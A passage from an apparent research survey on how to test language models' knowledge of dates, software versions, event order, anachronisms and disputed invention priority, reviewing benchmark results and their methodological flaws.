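The subject made a much larger difference. With whole periods, models averaged about 80% on heads of state, 56% on companies, 43% on athletes and 26% on other organisations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that public sources contain far less information about when people changed jobs or clubs than about when presidents took office. The reference dates for those changes may also be less reliable. The researchers had to correct Wikidata's records for athletes because loans between football clubs had muddled the dates.

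The test also included questions about dates before the subject's first record, such as who was president of the United States in 1712, for which the right answer was "Unknown". GPT-4o got 98% of these right. But Qwen 2.5 7B got 96%, although it knew only 33% of the facts in the single-day questions, so a high score here may just mean that a model says "Unknown" readily.

Extra text in the prompt can distort a test of a model's stored knowledge of dates. In one experiment, five models' scores fell by an average of 48% when a question about an earlier office-holder came with an accurate paragraph about the current one. Such tests should therefore run without search or documents in the prompt.

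### Software versions

Software is a good subject for dating tests because public archives record when each version came out. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming problems from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and told them to note the version of each outside library next to it in their code. They then looked up each version's release date in the Python archive.

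For all ten models, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. The table shows the five models for which the paper gives enough detail to compare the dates.

| Model | Cutoff | Where the cutoff comes from | Median version came out | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | April 2024 | The model's own answer | July 2023 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | Developer | About April 2024 | 16 |
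| Qwen3 30B | December 2024 | The model's own answer | May 2023 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | December 2024 | The model's own answer | March 2023 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | January 2026 | The model's own answer | June 2023 | 31 |

The shortest and longest lags both rely on cutoffs that the models themselves reported, which are weak evidence. The median versions for the four Chinese models came out within four months of one another, but the models' supposed cutoffs are up to 21 months apart, so most of the difference between their lags comes from the cutoffs. It is safer to conclude that these models favour versions from around 2023 than to rely on any single lag.

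The models may still have seen newer versions in their training data. They weren't asked for the latest version, and three quarters of the problems were from 2020 to 2022, which may have nudged them towards older code. The test mainly measures which version a model gives by default, and Wang and colleagues suggest that popularity bias explains the preference for older ones. The popular library requests has more than 50 published versions, but 75% of the models' choices were version 2.31.0.

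Of the 26,691 library uses, 2,998 (11.2%) had a version that the archive did not list. In 92% of these, the model invented a version number that followed the library's numbering style but had never been released. In most of the rest, it got the package name wrong. Some of the invented versions are close to real ones. A common one was version 4.8.0 of OpenCV's Python package, where the real releases have names like 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76. Leaving off the last part is like giving a month when the question asks for a day, and a grader could label it "partially correct".

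Eight of the models sometimes named versions that came out after their cutoffs. Six of them gave version 2.2.5 of the NumPy library, released in April 2025, although their listed cutoffs ranged from April 2024 to January 2025. The researchers conclude that the models were extending the numbering pattern. That may be right, but four of the six cutoffs again came from the models' own answers, so some of these models may have newer training data than their listed cutoffs suggest.

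*CODEMENV* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) asked models more directly when something changed. It gave them code that would not run with a particular version of a library, and asked which function had changed, how, and in which version. An answer was correct only if it gave the right kind of change, a version number within 0.5 of the true one and, where relevant, the function's replacement. Six models averaged 34%, and the best, DeepSeek-V3, scored 42%. The researchers attribute its lead to better recall of the version. The average understates how well models know versions, because an answer with the right version could still be marked wrong for either of the other two parts.

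The tolerance of 0.5 is also set in the wrong unit. Read as decimals, NumPy 1.16 and 1.26 are only 0.1 apart, so a model that gave one instead of the other would pass, although they were released more than four years apart. NumPy 1.26 and the next release, 2.0, are 0.74 apart, so a model that confused those two would fail. Converting each version to its release date and setting the tolerance in months avoids both problems.

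A tester can also check whether a model can write code for a given library version, without asking it for dates. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) had models write code for 328 problems that each named a library version, then ran the code. They chose versions released between 2014 and 2023 so that they would fall within most models' training data. The leading models of early 2025 passed 48–51% of the time. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini used an old option that version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn no longer accepted. Running the code removes the need for a reference answer or a judge, but a failure does not show whether the model had the version wrong or made some other mistake.

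### How fame affects dating accuracy

Li offers the most direct evidence on how fame relates to accuracy, from tests of 201 models, including some from 2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. For 78 of the questions, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page. The number of languages in which Wikipedia has an article on the subject had a weaker correlation, 0.50 over all 557 Wikidata questions, and added nothing once Li took page views into account. Li picked the questions to cover a wide range of difficulty, so the link might be weaker in an ordinary sample.

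A subject's fame helps models less when they are asked for a date than when they are asked for a name. Li compared questions that asked for a subject's name with questions that asked for its founding or opening year.

| Wikipedia language editions | Questions | Correct on names | Correct on years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% |

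Accuracy on names kept rising with fame, but accuracy on years levelled off. The slight fall in the last row may be chance, since that row covers only 39 questions. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but very few say when it opened. A judge's ability to identify a product is therefore poor evidence that it can date the product correctly.

Accuracy also varied with the type of thing being dated. Models did 20 percentage points better on the founding years of journals than the journals' number of language editions would predict, and 12 points better than predicted on those of universities. They did 22 points worse than predicted on the opening years of bridges and 31 points worse on the founding years of towns. Li thinks journals do well because citations are full of names and years. The year and volume number in a citation often imply when the journal began,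 whereas a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of one web page.

Accuracy also varied with the subject's age. Models did best on subjects founded between 1900 and 1950, averaging 40% correct, compared with 25% for those from before 1800 and 26% for those from 2000 onwards. Li suggests that little has yet been written about the history of the newest subjects. The same problem may affect tests of how well models date recent technology, which can be widely known and still have little written history.

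When models don't know a year, they often make one up. In Li's tests, 37–47% of responses to year questions were wrong, compared with less than 1% for capital cities. Wrong years usually look plausible, so the model has little sign that its answer is wrong, and neither does a judge without a reference answer.

Location can matter as much as fame. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) asked six models, including three from the GPT-5 family, for the founding year, industry, headquarters and key people of about 2,000 listed companies from 15 stock indices around the world. Without documents, every model did better on companies from large English-speaking markets than on those from smaller or emerging ones. The main results combine the four kinds of question, so they don't show the size of the gap for founding years alone. Still, a test that takes its products only from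 American companies will probably overstate how well a model dates products from elsewhere.

### What is known about inventions

No published test seems to include direct questions about the dates of a broad set of inventions or other first occurrences. The closest evidence comes from Li's questions about founding and opening years and from *CODEMENV*, in which 79 of the 212 changes to Python functions were additions of new functions. *CODEMENV* does not report separate scores for those additions.

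Inventions are probably harder to date than either. A university usually has one official founding year, while an invention can have several existence dates, and people may disagree about who was first. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 was at least 95% accurate at telling possible from impossible events when something had a clear first possible date, but its mistakes included calling some early uses of a technology impossible. That would fit with a model dating technologies too late, as Llama 3.1 did with historical events.

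A tester can check whether fame distorts a model's dates by pairing each famous product with an obscure predecessor, such as the iPhone with the IBM Simon, and asking when each was first sold. If fame does distort the dates, the model will tend to date the predecessors too late, closer to their famous successors. The mean signed error would then be clearly positive for the predecessors and close to zero for the famous products.

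## Testing whether a model can order events and spot anachronisms

A model can give the right years for two events and still get their order wrong. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77% of the events in the tests by Wallat and colleagues. When asked whether one of two events happened before the other, it was right 70.1% of the time for events ten years apart and 86.6% for events a century apart, where guessing would score about 50%. At 77% accuracy, GPT-4 would recall both years correctly for 59% of pairs (0.77 × 0.77), so comparing those years and guessing on the other pairs would score about 80%. Its score for events ten years apart was lower than that, so it was not making full use of the dates it could recall. The results for the other models are harder to trust because three of them have exactly the same score at gaps of 1, 10 and 100 years.

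### What temporal reasoning tests ask

Temporal reasoning means working with dates, durations and order, rather than recalling a single date. Most tests of it cover some mix of four skills.

| Skill | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date arithmetic | What date is 90 days after 9 January 2007? | 9 April 2007 |
| Order | Did Apple announce the iPhone before IBM sold the Simon? | No |
| Duration | How many days passed between the iPhone's announcement and its first sale? | 171 |
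| Overlap | Did Apple sell iPhones while George W. Bush was president? | Yes |

Anyone with a calendar can answer the arithmetic question, but the other three also require facts about the world, so a wrong answer to one of them could come from a missing fact or from bad reasoning.

Researchers have built several large collections of such questions. Chen, Wang and Wang (2021), in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, introduced TimeQA, which asks about facts that change over time. They took the facts from Wikidata, matched them to Wikipedia pages and had crowd workers check them. *TimeBench* (2023) divides the field into three levels: understanding expressions of time, common sense about time, and relations between events. TRAM (Wang and Zhao, 2024) has multiple-choice questions on order, arithmetic, frequency and duration. *Test of Time* (2024) separates arithmetic from what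 it calls semantic tasks, such as working out which event came first. It also varies the order of the facts, which the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as a way to catch models that rely on shortcuts.

A newer test measures how much of the difficulty comes from the facts. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, January 2026) gave 13 models 600 puzzles, each asking for every date that fits several clues. A puzzle might ask for a Friday in June, after the 20th, in the year Apple first sold the iPhone. The answers are 22 and 29 June 2007, and a model that gives only one of them fails.

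Wang and Dong also made a version of each puzzle that spells out the dates behind the clues, so that "the year Apple first sold the iPhone" would become "2007". Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the original puzzles and 84.7% of the rewritten ones, while GPT-4.1 solved 35.2% and 63.0%. So about 29 points of GPT-5's shortfall came from failing to turn clues into dates, and 15 from failing to combine the dates correctly. Web search helped with the original puzzles, but the models nearly always did better when the dates were in the question. One of the researchers tried 30 puzzles with a web browser, which gave an estimated human score of 80%.

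### Sorting events whose dates the model knows

In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, published in November 2025, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman limited how much gaps in knowledge could affect their tests of ordering. They collected more than 1,000 events from Wikipedia's timeline of the 20th century, asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each one separately, and kept only the events for which its answer matched the reference year exactly. They then picked 100 of these, one for each year of the century.

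Next they gave GPT-4.1 shuffled lists of these events, 20 of each length, and told it to return the events from earliest to latest, with no commentary.

| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order | Average rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.94 | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.96 | 94% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.96 | 93% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.79 | 83% |

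The rank correlation here is Spearman's, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Small mistakes barely lower it. If a model swaps two neighbouring events in a list of ten, the correlation is still 0.99, but the list no longer counts as perfect.

The last column comes from Kendall's tau, another measure in the paper. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten events make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means that about 42 of them are in the right order. GPT-4.1 got the broad sequence right and a few details wrong. That may be good enough for a rough timeline, but not for deciding which of two similar products came first.

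The perfect score for two events is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that orders a pair correctly 86% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 in about 5% of attempts at the test.

### Why long lists fail

A list of ten events is in perfect order only if all nine neighbouring pairs are. If a model gets each pair right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right 63% of the time (0.95⁹). This falls to 38% for 20 events and less than 1% for 100.

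GPT-4.1 did much worse than this. It ordered 94% of all pairs correctly, but under the same assumptions, getting 10% of ten-event lists right implies only about 77% accuracy on neighbouring pairs. A gap is expected because neighbouring events are closest in time and so hardest to order. Ten events from one century are typically about nine years from their neighbours, while the first and last are usually many decades apart. The 77% is rough, since one misplaced event can make several comparisons wrong at once.

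Spreading the events out helped little. When they ranged from AD 43 to 2025, GPT-4.1 correctly ordered 55% of five-event lists and 20% of ten-event lists, only two more lists of each length than before. It correctly ordered none of the lists with 15 or more events.

GPT-4.1 had given the correct year for all the 20th-century events, so missing knowledge cannot explain its mistakes. A more likely cause is the instruction to return only the finished list, which kept the model from writing down the years and comparing them. A tester who needs a reliable order can ask for each date separately and have a program sort them, which would have put these 100 events in perfect order every time.

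### The effect of reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much reasoning to allow. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested how this reasoning affects models' ability to order US presidents, leaving out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive. The table shows how often each model put a list of names in perfect order.

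| Names in the list | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, minimal effort | GPT-5, medium or high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 36% | 40% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 15% | 100% |
| 43 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At low effort, GPT-5 made a single mistake, in one list of 25 names. The paper's results for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for this kind of reasoning, are inconsistent. The text describes the model as sorting every list perfectly, but a table in the appendix shows its score falling from 100% at five names to 90% at ten and 55% at 43. The GPT-5 result is therefore more reliable. By either account, Claude did far better with extended thinking than without it.

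Claude's reasoning on one list of 30 names shows how the extra text helps. The model first wrote out the presidents with their years in office, then marked those who weren't on the list, and then put the rest in order. Wang and Dong found that telling a model how to reason is no substitute for this reasoning. When they added detailed step-by-step instructions to their puzzles, GPT-5's score fell from 55.3% to 47.3%.

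Presidents are unusually easy to order because many books and web pages list them all in sequence. GPT-4.1 seems to have relied on that memorised sequence. Its rank correlation was perfect for the full list of 43, but lower for random selections of 10 to 30 names. It also added presidents who weren't in the prompt, most often Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and left out others, most often James K. Polk and Andrew Jackson. The additions, at least, are consistent with popularity bias. Only GPT-4.1 was tested on 20th-century events, so the perfect scores on presidents do not show that GPT-5 could sort a hundred less familiar events.

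Reasoning made an even larger difference when the model had to choose the names itself. The researchers gave models all 43 names and asked for those born in Ohio or Virginia, in order of when they served. GPT-4.1 never picked the right 15 in 100 attempts and wrongly included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore every time. Claude 3.7 picked the right names in 2 attempts without extended thinking and in 98 with it. GPT-5 at medium effort got both the names and the order right in all 100.

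A question such as "Which of these phones came out before 2007, from oldest to newest?" requires a model to select the right phones and put them in order. A tester should score the two steps separately, because a model can get one right and the other wrong.

Even with reasoning, newer models can struggle when they have to work out many relations at once. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models on 360 stories. For each pair of events in a story, the models had to choose among 13 time relations, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with medium reasoning effort, was right on 82.3% of the pairs it answered in stories with 8 to 15 events, but on 68.6% in stories with more than 40.

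The model also gave no usable answer for 40% of all pairs, mostly because it wrote one symbol too many or too few in a row of its answer table. A program that allowed for such errors could recover many of these answers, so a low score on a long ordering task can reflect bad formatting as well as bad reasoning. The models were fairly good at recognising that one event came before another or happened during it, but almost never recognised partial overlaps.

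### When two things could have coincided

To spot an anachronism, a model has to check whether the things in a sentence existed at the same time. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a test of this. In one example, a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, which is impossible because the battle ended long before the iPhone existed.

Two or more things could have coincided only if the latest start is no later than the earliest end. Something that still exists has no end date, so only its start matters. The example below applies this rule to presidents using a telephone in office, taking 1877 as the telephone's first year, as Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman do.

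| President | In office | Latest start | Earliest end | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln | 1861–1865 | 1877 (telephone) | 1865 | No |
| Theodore Roosevelt | 1901–1909 | 1901 (presidency) | 1909 | Yes |
| Ulysses S. Grant | 1869–1877 | 1877 (telephone) | 1877 | Too close to tell |

"Possible" means only that the dates allow it. Somebody would still need a record to show that Roosevelt did use a telephone.

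Grant's case shows why whole years are too coarse near a boundary. The years overlap, but Grant left office in March 1877, so the answer depends on the month when telephones became available. It also depends on whether the existence date refers to a telephone somewhere in the country or one in the White House. To avoid such cases, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman defined a grey zone for each technology, from its invention to its first recorded use in the White House. They intended to exclude any president whose term overlapped that zone.

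### False alarms and missed anachronisms

GPT-4.1 correctly labelled between 98.2% and 99.8% of statements about presidents and technologies as possible or impossible when given lists of 6 or 20. The paper reports 90.8% to 95.0% for lists of 10, but these figures are probably a copying mistake, because they are identical to those in a separate test of presidents' lifetimes.

The few errors cluster around presidents who served in the early years of a technology. GPT-4.1 wrongly ruled out photographs of Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore in office, although photography was practical by the 1840s and both men served around 1850. The prompt had even included a sample answer that Polk, who served before both of them, could have appeared in a photograph. GPT-4.1 also ruled out a railway journey by William Henry Harrison in 1841, when American railways were already running. Such mistakes could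 come from dating a technology by when it became common instead of when it first existed.

Another of the paper's false alarms looks like a mistake in the answer key. GPT-4.1 said that Grant could not have used the White House telephone, and the researchers marked this wrong. But by their own account, the White House had no telephone until 1879, two years after Grant left office. The model was right, and the paper's grey-zone rule should have excluded the question.

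The model also missed some anachronisms. It accepted that George W. Bush and Barack Obama could have used generative AI in office, though the paper dates the technology to around 2020. It also accepted that John Quincy Adams could have been photographed in office between 1825 and 1829. The researchers count that as an error because they date practical photography to 1839, but their own list of historical events dates the invention of photography to 1826, which would make the photograph possible under the overlap rule.

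The lifetimes test asked whether two, three or four presidents were all alive at the same time. The figures reported here come from lists of six questions that all had the same right answer, either yes or no.

| Presidents in the question | Correct when the answer was yes | Correct when the answer was no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 95.5% |

GPT-4.1 denied real overlaps more often when it had more people to compare. Checking whether lifespans overlap requires only the latest birth and the earliest death, but finding them among four people means comparing eight dates, and the prompt again allowed no explanation. The researchers did not run the anachronism tests on reasoning models.

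An earlier version of the test included a question about whether Rutherford B. Hayes could have exchanged a letter with Dwight D. Eisenhower. GPT-4.1 first answered no, then stated that their lives overlapped between 1890 and 1893 and called the exchange possible by date but implausible. Eisenhower was a small child at the time. A question about possibility should therefore specify that only the dates matter, or the model may judge plausibility instead.

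When real anachronisms are rare, most of a judge's flags can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain an anachronism. If it catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will flag about 48 bad answers and 95 good ones. Two thirds of its flags would be wrong, although it would judge about 90% of the answers correctly.

Tests with pictures show that models can recognise a modern object without considering its date. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used an image model to insert modern objects into 1,600 photographs taken between 1870 and 1929, then asked 18 models whether the object was in the picture and whether the scene fitted the stated country and period. Even when they recognised the object, GPT-4o accepted the scene as historical about a quarter of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 9% of the time.

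Rejection rates also depended on the object. On average, the 18 models rejected 59.9% of the scenes in which they had recognised a helicopter, but only 20.1% of those in which they had recognised a traffic cone. This may be because the history of helicopters is much better known. Here too, models sometimes raised false alarms, rejecting scenes when the inserted object did belong to the period. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 15.7% of the scenes in which it had recognised the object, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o.

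Giving a model the relevant date can make it much better at spotting anachronisms. Park and colleagues selected 84 pairs of original and edited photographs in which most of the models they were comparing had accepted the edited scene. GPT-4o judged both photographs correctly in 10.7% of the pairs, but in 92.9% when the question also stated when the object was invented or came into wide use. Llama 3.2 11B stayed at 4.8%, so not every model can use the extra information. The experiment does not show whether GPT-4o lacked the dates or knew them but did not use them.

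### What a high score means for obscure things

Many benchmark questions about time may depend more on general knowledge than on reasoning. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested this in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (October 2026) by training six small models on the arithmetic or semantic part of TRAM or Test of Time. Scores on the part used for training rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points, but scores on the matching part of the other benchmark changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. If the models had become better at date arithmetic in general, they should have improved on both benchmarks.

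The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how much each question depended on each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. After training on questions about time, the models improved most on questions that required everyday knowledge, social science or reading comprehension, even when the training questions were chosen to test logic or arithmetic. Training on difficult logic and mathematics questions unrelated to time barely changed the average score on questions about time.

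These models had at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer skills better. An exploratory run with a 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.7 points from one arithmetic test to the other. The results also do not contradict the benefit of reasoning in the sorting tests, where Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman had removed the events that the model could not date, and long lists required many comparisons. Most benchmark questions require little logic or arithmetic, so there is less for extra reasoning to improve.

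These benchmarks mostly test knowledge of how the world usually works, such as the fact that lunch comes before dinner. Abbood and colleagues describe this as remembering "how time typically works". A model can have this knowledge without knowing when a forgotten pocket computer went on sale, so a high score on TRAM or Test of Time is weak evidence that it can date obscure things.

A high score on the sorting tests has a different limit, because the knowledge check removes the items that a model gets wrong. A hypothetical model might always order two products correctly when it knows both years, and guess otherwise. If it knows the years of 90% of famous products, it knows both years for 81% of famous pairs and orders 90.5% of all famous pairs correctly. If it knows the years of 40% of obscure products, it knows both years for 16% of obscure pairs and orders 58% of them all correctly, barely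 better than chance. After a knowledge check, it would score 100% on both groups.

Real models will often do better than this on products that came out decades apart, since a rough idea of each date is enough to order them. They could do worse than chance if fame leads them to date an obscure product later than its famous successor.

A tester who cares about obscure products should report how many of them passed the knowledge check, how well the model ordered those that passed, and how well it ordered the full set. The pairs should include some products released only months apart, and the test should use the same reasoning setting as the real evaluation. GPT-5's results with presidents show that testing a judge at high reasoning effort and then running it at minimal effort to save money would be misleading.

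## Asking a model who was first

A model that can date a product correctly may still be wrong about whether it was first, because it may fail to recall an earlier rival. Better recall would help, but the history of inventions also makes it hard to determine who was first, even with perfect recall.

### Why "first" may have no single answer

People often invent the same thing independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that the history of science records thousands of such cases. He cited a list of about 150 that two other sociologists compiled in 1922, and noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiple discovery itself. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that a discovery made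 only once is the exception that needs explaining.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the claim on more than 40 million journal articles and found support for its core. It counted papers as multiple discoveries if they independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later work cited them instead. Two papers can do that without making the same discovery, so this measure is looser than a historian's list.

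Thomas Edison in the United States, Joseph Swan in Britain and Alexander Lodygin in Russia are rival claimants to the invention of the light bulb. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists them alongside Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who submitted nearly simultaneous patent applications for the telephone. According to an essay on the website Edge, Bell and Gray filed on the same day, so a model that knew both filing dates still couldn't use them to determine who was first.

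The name of a thing is also poor evidence of who discovered it. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that discoveries are routinely named after someone other than their first discoverer. He called this Stigler's law and credited Merton with the idea. Halley's Comet is an example, since people had seen it many centuries before Edmond Halley worked out its orbit. The number of times the name appears in a model's training text is not evidence of who saw the comet first.

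The answer to "Who invented the radio?" also depends on whether a demonstration or a patent application counts as the invention, and on whether a receiver alone is a radio. Alexander Popov demonstrated a radio receiver in Russia in May 1895, before any demonstration by Guglielmo Marconi. Marconi was the first of the two to apply for a patent, filing in Britain for wireless telegraphy in June 1896.

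### How models answer when the credit is disputed

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of such questions in *Same question, different history*. They chose 21 inventions and discoveries with rival claimants, nearly always from different nations, and asked eleven models about them in twelve languages. One form of the question was open, as in "Who invented the radio?" The other offered two names, in both orders, as in "Was the radio invented by Popov or by Marconi?" They sent each question to each model five times in June 2026 and analysed 75,896 answers.

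Of these answers, 60.5% presented the credit as contested. Another 34.9% named a main claimant but mentioned a rival or said that others sometimes get the credit. The remaining 4.6% named one claimant as settled fact, which the researchers call erasure.

That last figure makes the models look more careful than they are with an ordinary question. Only 252 of the 1,380 questions (18%) were open, one for each dispute in each language, and the rest supplied two names. Models gave a single name in 11.2% of answers to open questions and in 3.1% of answers to the others. Someone who asks who invented something, without suggesting names, should expect a rate closer to 11.2%.

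The share of single-name answers also varied widely by invention. It was 23.6% for insulin, 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket and 10.0% for the airplane, but 0.8% for radio and zero for calculus. Guey and colleagues point out that the first three each have a dominant English-speaking claimant, such as Frederick Banting for insulin. But the periodic table comes next at 9.0%, and its dominant claimant is the Russian Dmitri Mendeleev, so worldwide fame may matter more than language.

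About three in ten answers about insulin left out Nicolae Paulescu, the Romanian claimant to its discovery, even though two of the three insulin questions in each language named him.

### The language of the question

Guey and colleagues assigned each claimant the main language of the nation that claims the invention. They then compared how often answers in that language named the claimant with how often answers in the other eleven languages did.

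| Claimant | Invention | Language | Named in that language | Named in other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% | +37 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | +15 |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable type | Korean | 71% | 59% | +11 |
| Gutenberg | Movable type | German | 81% | 76% | +6 |
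| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% | +6 |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% | +2 |
| Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% | −1 |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures. Popov's gap is by far the largest. The researchers estimate that asking in a claimant's language raises the chance of a mention by 6.3 percentage points on average, after adjusting for answer length, question form and the claimant's prominence. The effect was stronger in open questions, which contained no names.

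Bell and the Wrights appeared in almost every answer in every language, but Edison was missing from about one in six answers on the light bulb. Lesser-known claimants did not always appear more often when the question was in their home language, as Paulescu's figures show.

The invention of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) served as a control because all three claimants are associated with English, so the dispute does not divide nations that speak different languages. The researchers report little or no language effect there. Still, answers in English named one of the three, Peter Mansfield, 4 points more often than answers in other languages (95% confidence interval 2 to 5). A gap of five or six points, like Meucci's, is therefore weak evidence that a model favours a nation's own claimant in that nation's language.

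The cause of the larger gaps is unclear. They tended to be larger for claimants with more official honours at home, such as stamps, statues and holidays. But Choe Yun-ui has none by the researchers' count, and answers in Korean still named him more often. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question explained almost none of the effect. Models may have absorbed national versions of the story from schoolbooks, news and forums, but the researchers could not measure this.

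### How far to trust the coding

No person read the 75,896 answers. GPT-4o-mini coded the answers from ten of the models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite coded GPT-4o-mini's answers, so that neither graded itself. As a check, Gemini also coded the answers from the other ten models, which gave two independent codes for every answer from nine of them.

| What the two coders had to decide | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
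|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer named a given claimant | 98.4% | 0.95 |
| Whether it gave one name as settled fact | 97.0% | 0.60 |
| Which of the three categories it belonged to | 79.1% | 0.61 |

The naming rates are therefore the most reliable result. The split between "contested" and "main claimant plus rival" is the least reliable, because most of the disagreements were about which of those two labels applied. Guey and colleagues treat that split as exploratory. The finding that about 95% of answers acknowledged some dispute is safer to cite than the finding that 60.5% called the credit contested.

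Two models can also make the same mistake. For instance, both might recognise a name more easily in its own script than in a transliteration, which would exaggerate the gaps for Popov and Bi Sheng. The language effect shrank but remained when the researchers kept only claimants whose language uses the Latin alphabet. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the coders saw the question. If they did, they could have credited an answer with a name that appeared only in the question.

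The study mainly measures which names a model brings up. It has no answer key for who was first, and a model may name Popov and then reject his claim. The results show that the wording and language of a question can lead a model to leave out a claimant, but not how often a model credits the wrong person with being first.

### Fame in citations and author lists

Research on citations provides a larger body of evidence on whether models favour already famous work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write replacements that cited the same number of real works. For the same type of citation, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. They also chose older papers.

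Part of this gap is to be expected, because all 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not know some of the newest work those papers cited. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. But the preference for popular, older papers was strongest where the original sentence disagreed with another work or compared the paper with competing work. Human authors tended to cite newer and less famous papers in those sentences, which are also where a reader might expect to find an overlooked rival.

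Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields. The real papers they gave had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. This comparison overstates the models' bias toward highly cited papers, because the prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" work, which should have more citations than average.

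Models still favour some papers over others when the signs of fame are hidden. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 and let them cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. The most-cited tenth of the papers got 23.3% to 30.2% of the models' citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from different companies favoured largely the same papers.

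Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no such shared preference, although one of them completed most of that part. The models might recognise well-known papers from their abstracts, or they might apply similar standards for a good abstract. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, removing names from a list of claimants is unlikely to remove a model's preference among them, and when several models agree, their answers are not independent evidence.

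Fame also affects how well models recall who worked with whom. *Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025) asked three models to list the coauthors of 1,596 researchers and compared the lists with a bibliographic database. On a scale where 1 is best, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for highly cited researchers and 0.35 for little-cited ones when loose surname matches counted. With strict matching, the scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, so the relative gap grew. With loose matching, all three models scored similarly low on little-cited researchers (0.32 to 0.35) and differed mainly on highly cited ones (0.49 to 0.70). A stronger model may therefore know much more about famous inventors but hardly any more about obscure ones.

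In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Berman, Chang and colleagues asked eleven models who wrote a given quotation. Accuracy rose with the author's fame, and even GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author only about a quarter of the time. The study bears only indirectly on priority, because a quotation has one author and no rival claimants. The task therefore tests whether a model can recall a name, not whether it can judge who came first.

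One finding that does carry over is that some models left out a quotation's author when asked for its context, even though the researchers had supplied the name among five examples. Llama 4 Maverick failed to give the right author in 15% to 32% of cases, depending on the group of authors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in under 3%. A model that doesn't mention a claimant may still have information about the claim, so it is worth asking about the claim directly.

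### Working through a priority question

Given this evidence, it makes sense to use a model to find candidates and dated records to choose between them. The invention of printing shows how to do this.

The tester first needs to define the claim. "Who invented printing?" could refer to carved wooden blocks, movable type, metal type or the printing press. If the tester means movable type of any material, the question becomes "Who first printed with movable type, whatever it was made of?" The tester also has to decide what evidence counts, because the answer can depend on whether written reports of lost books are enough or a surviving book is required.

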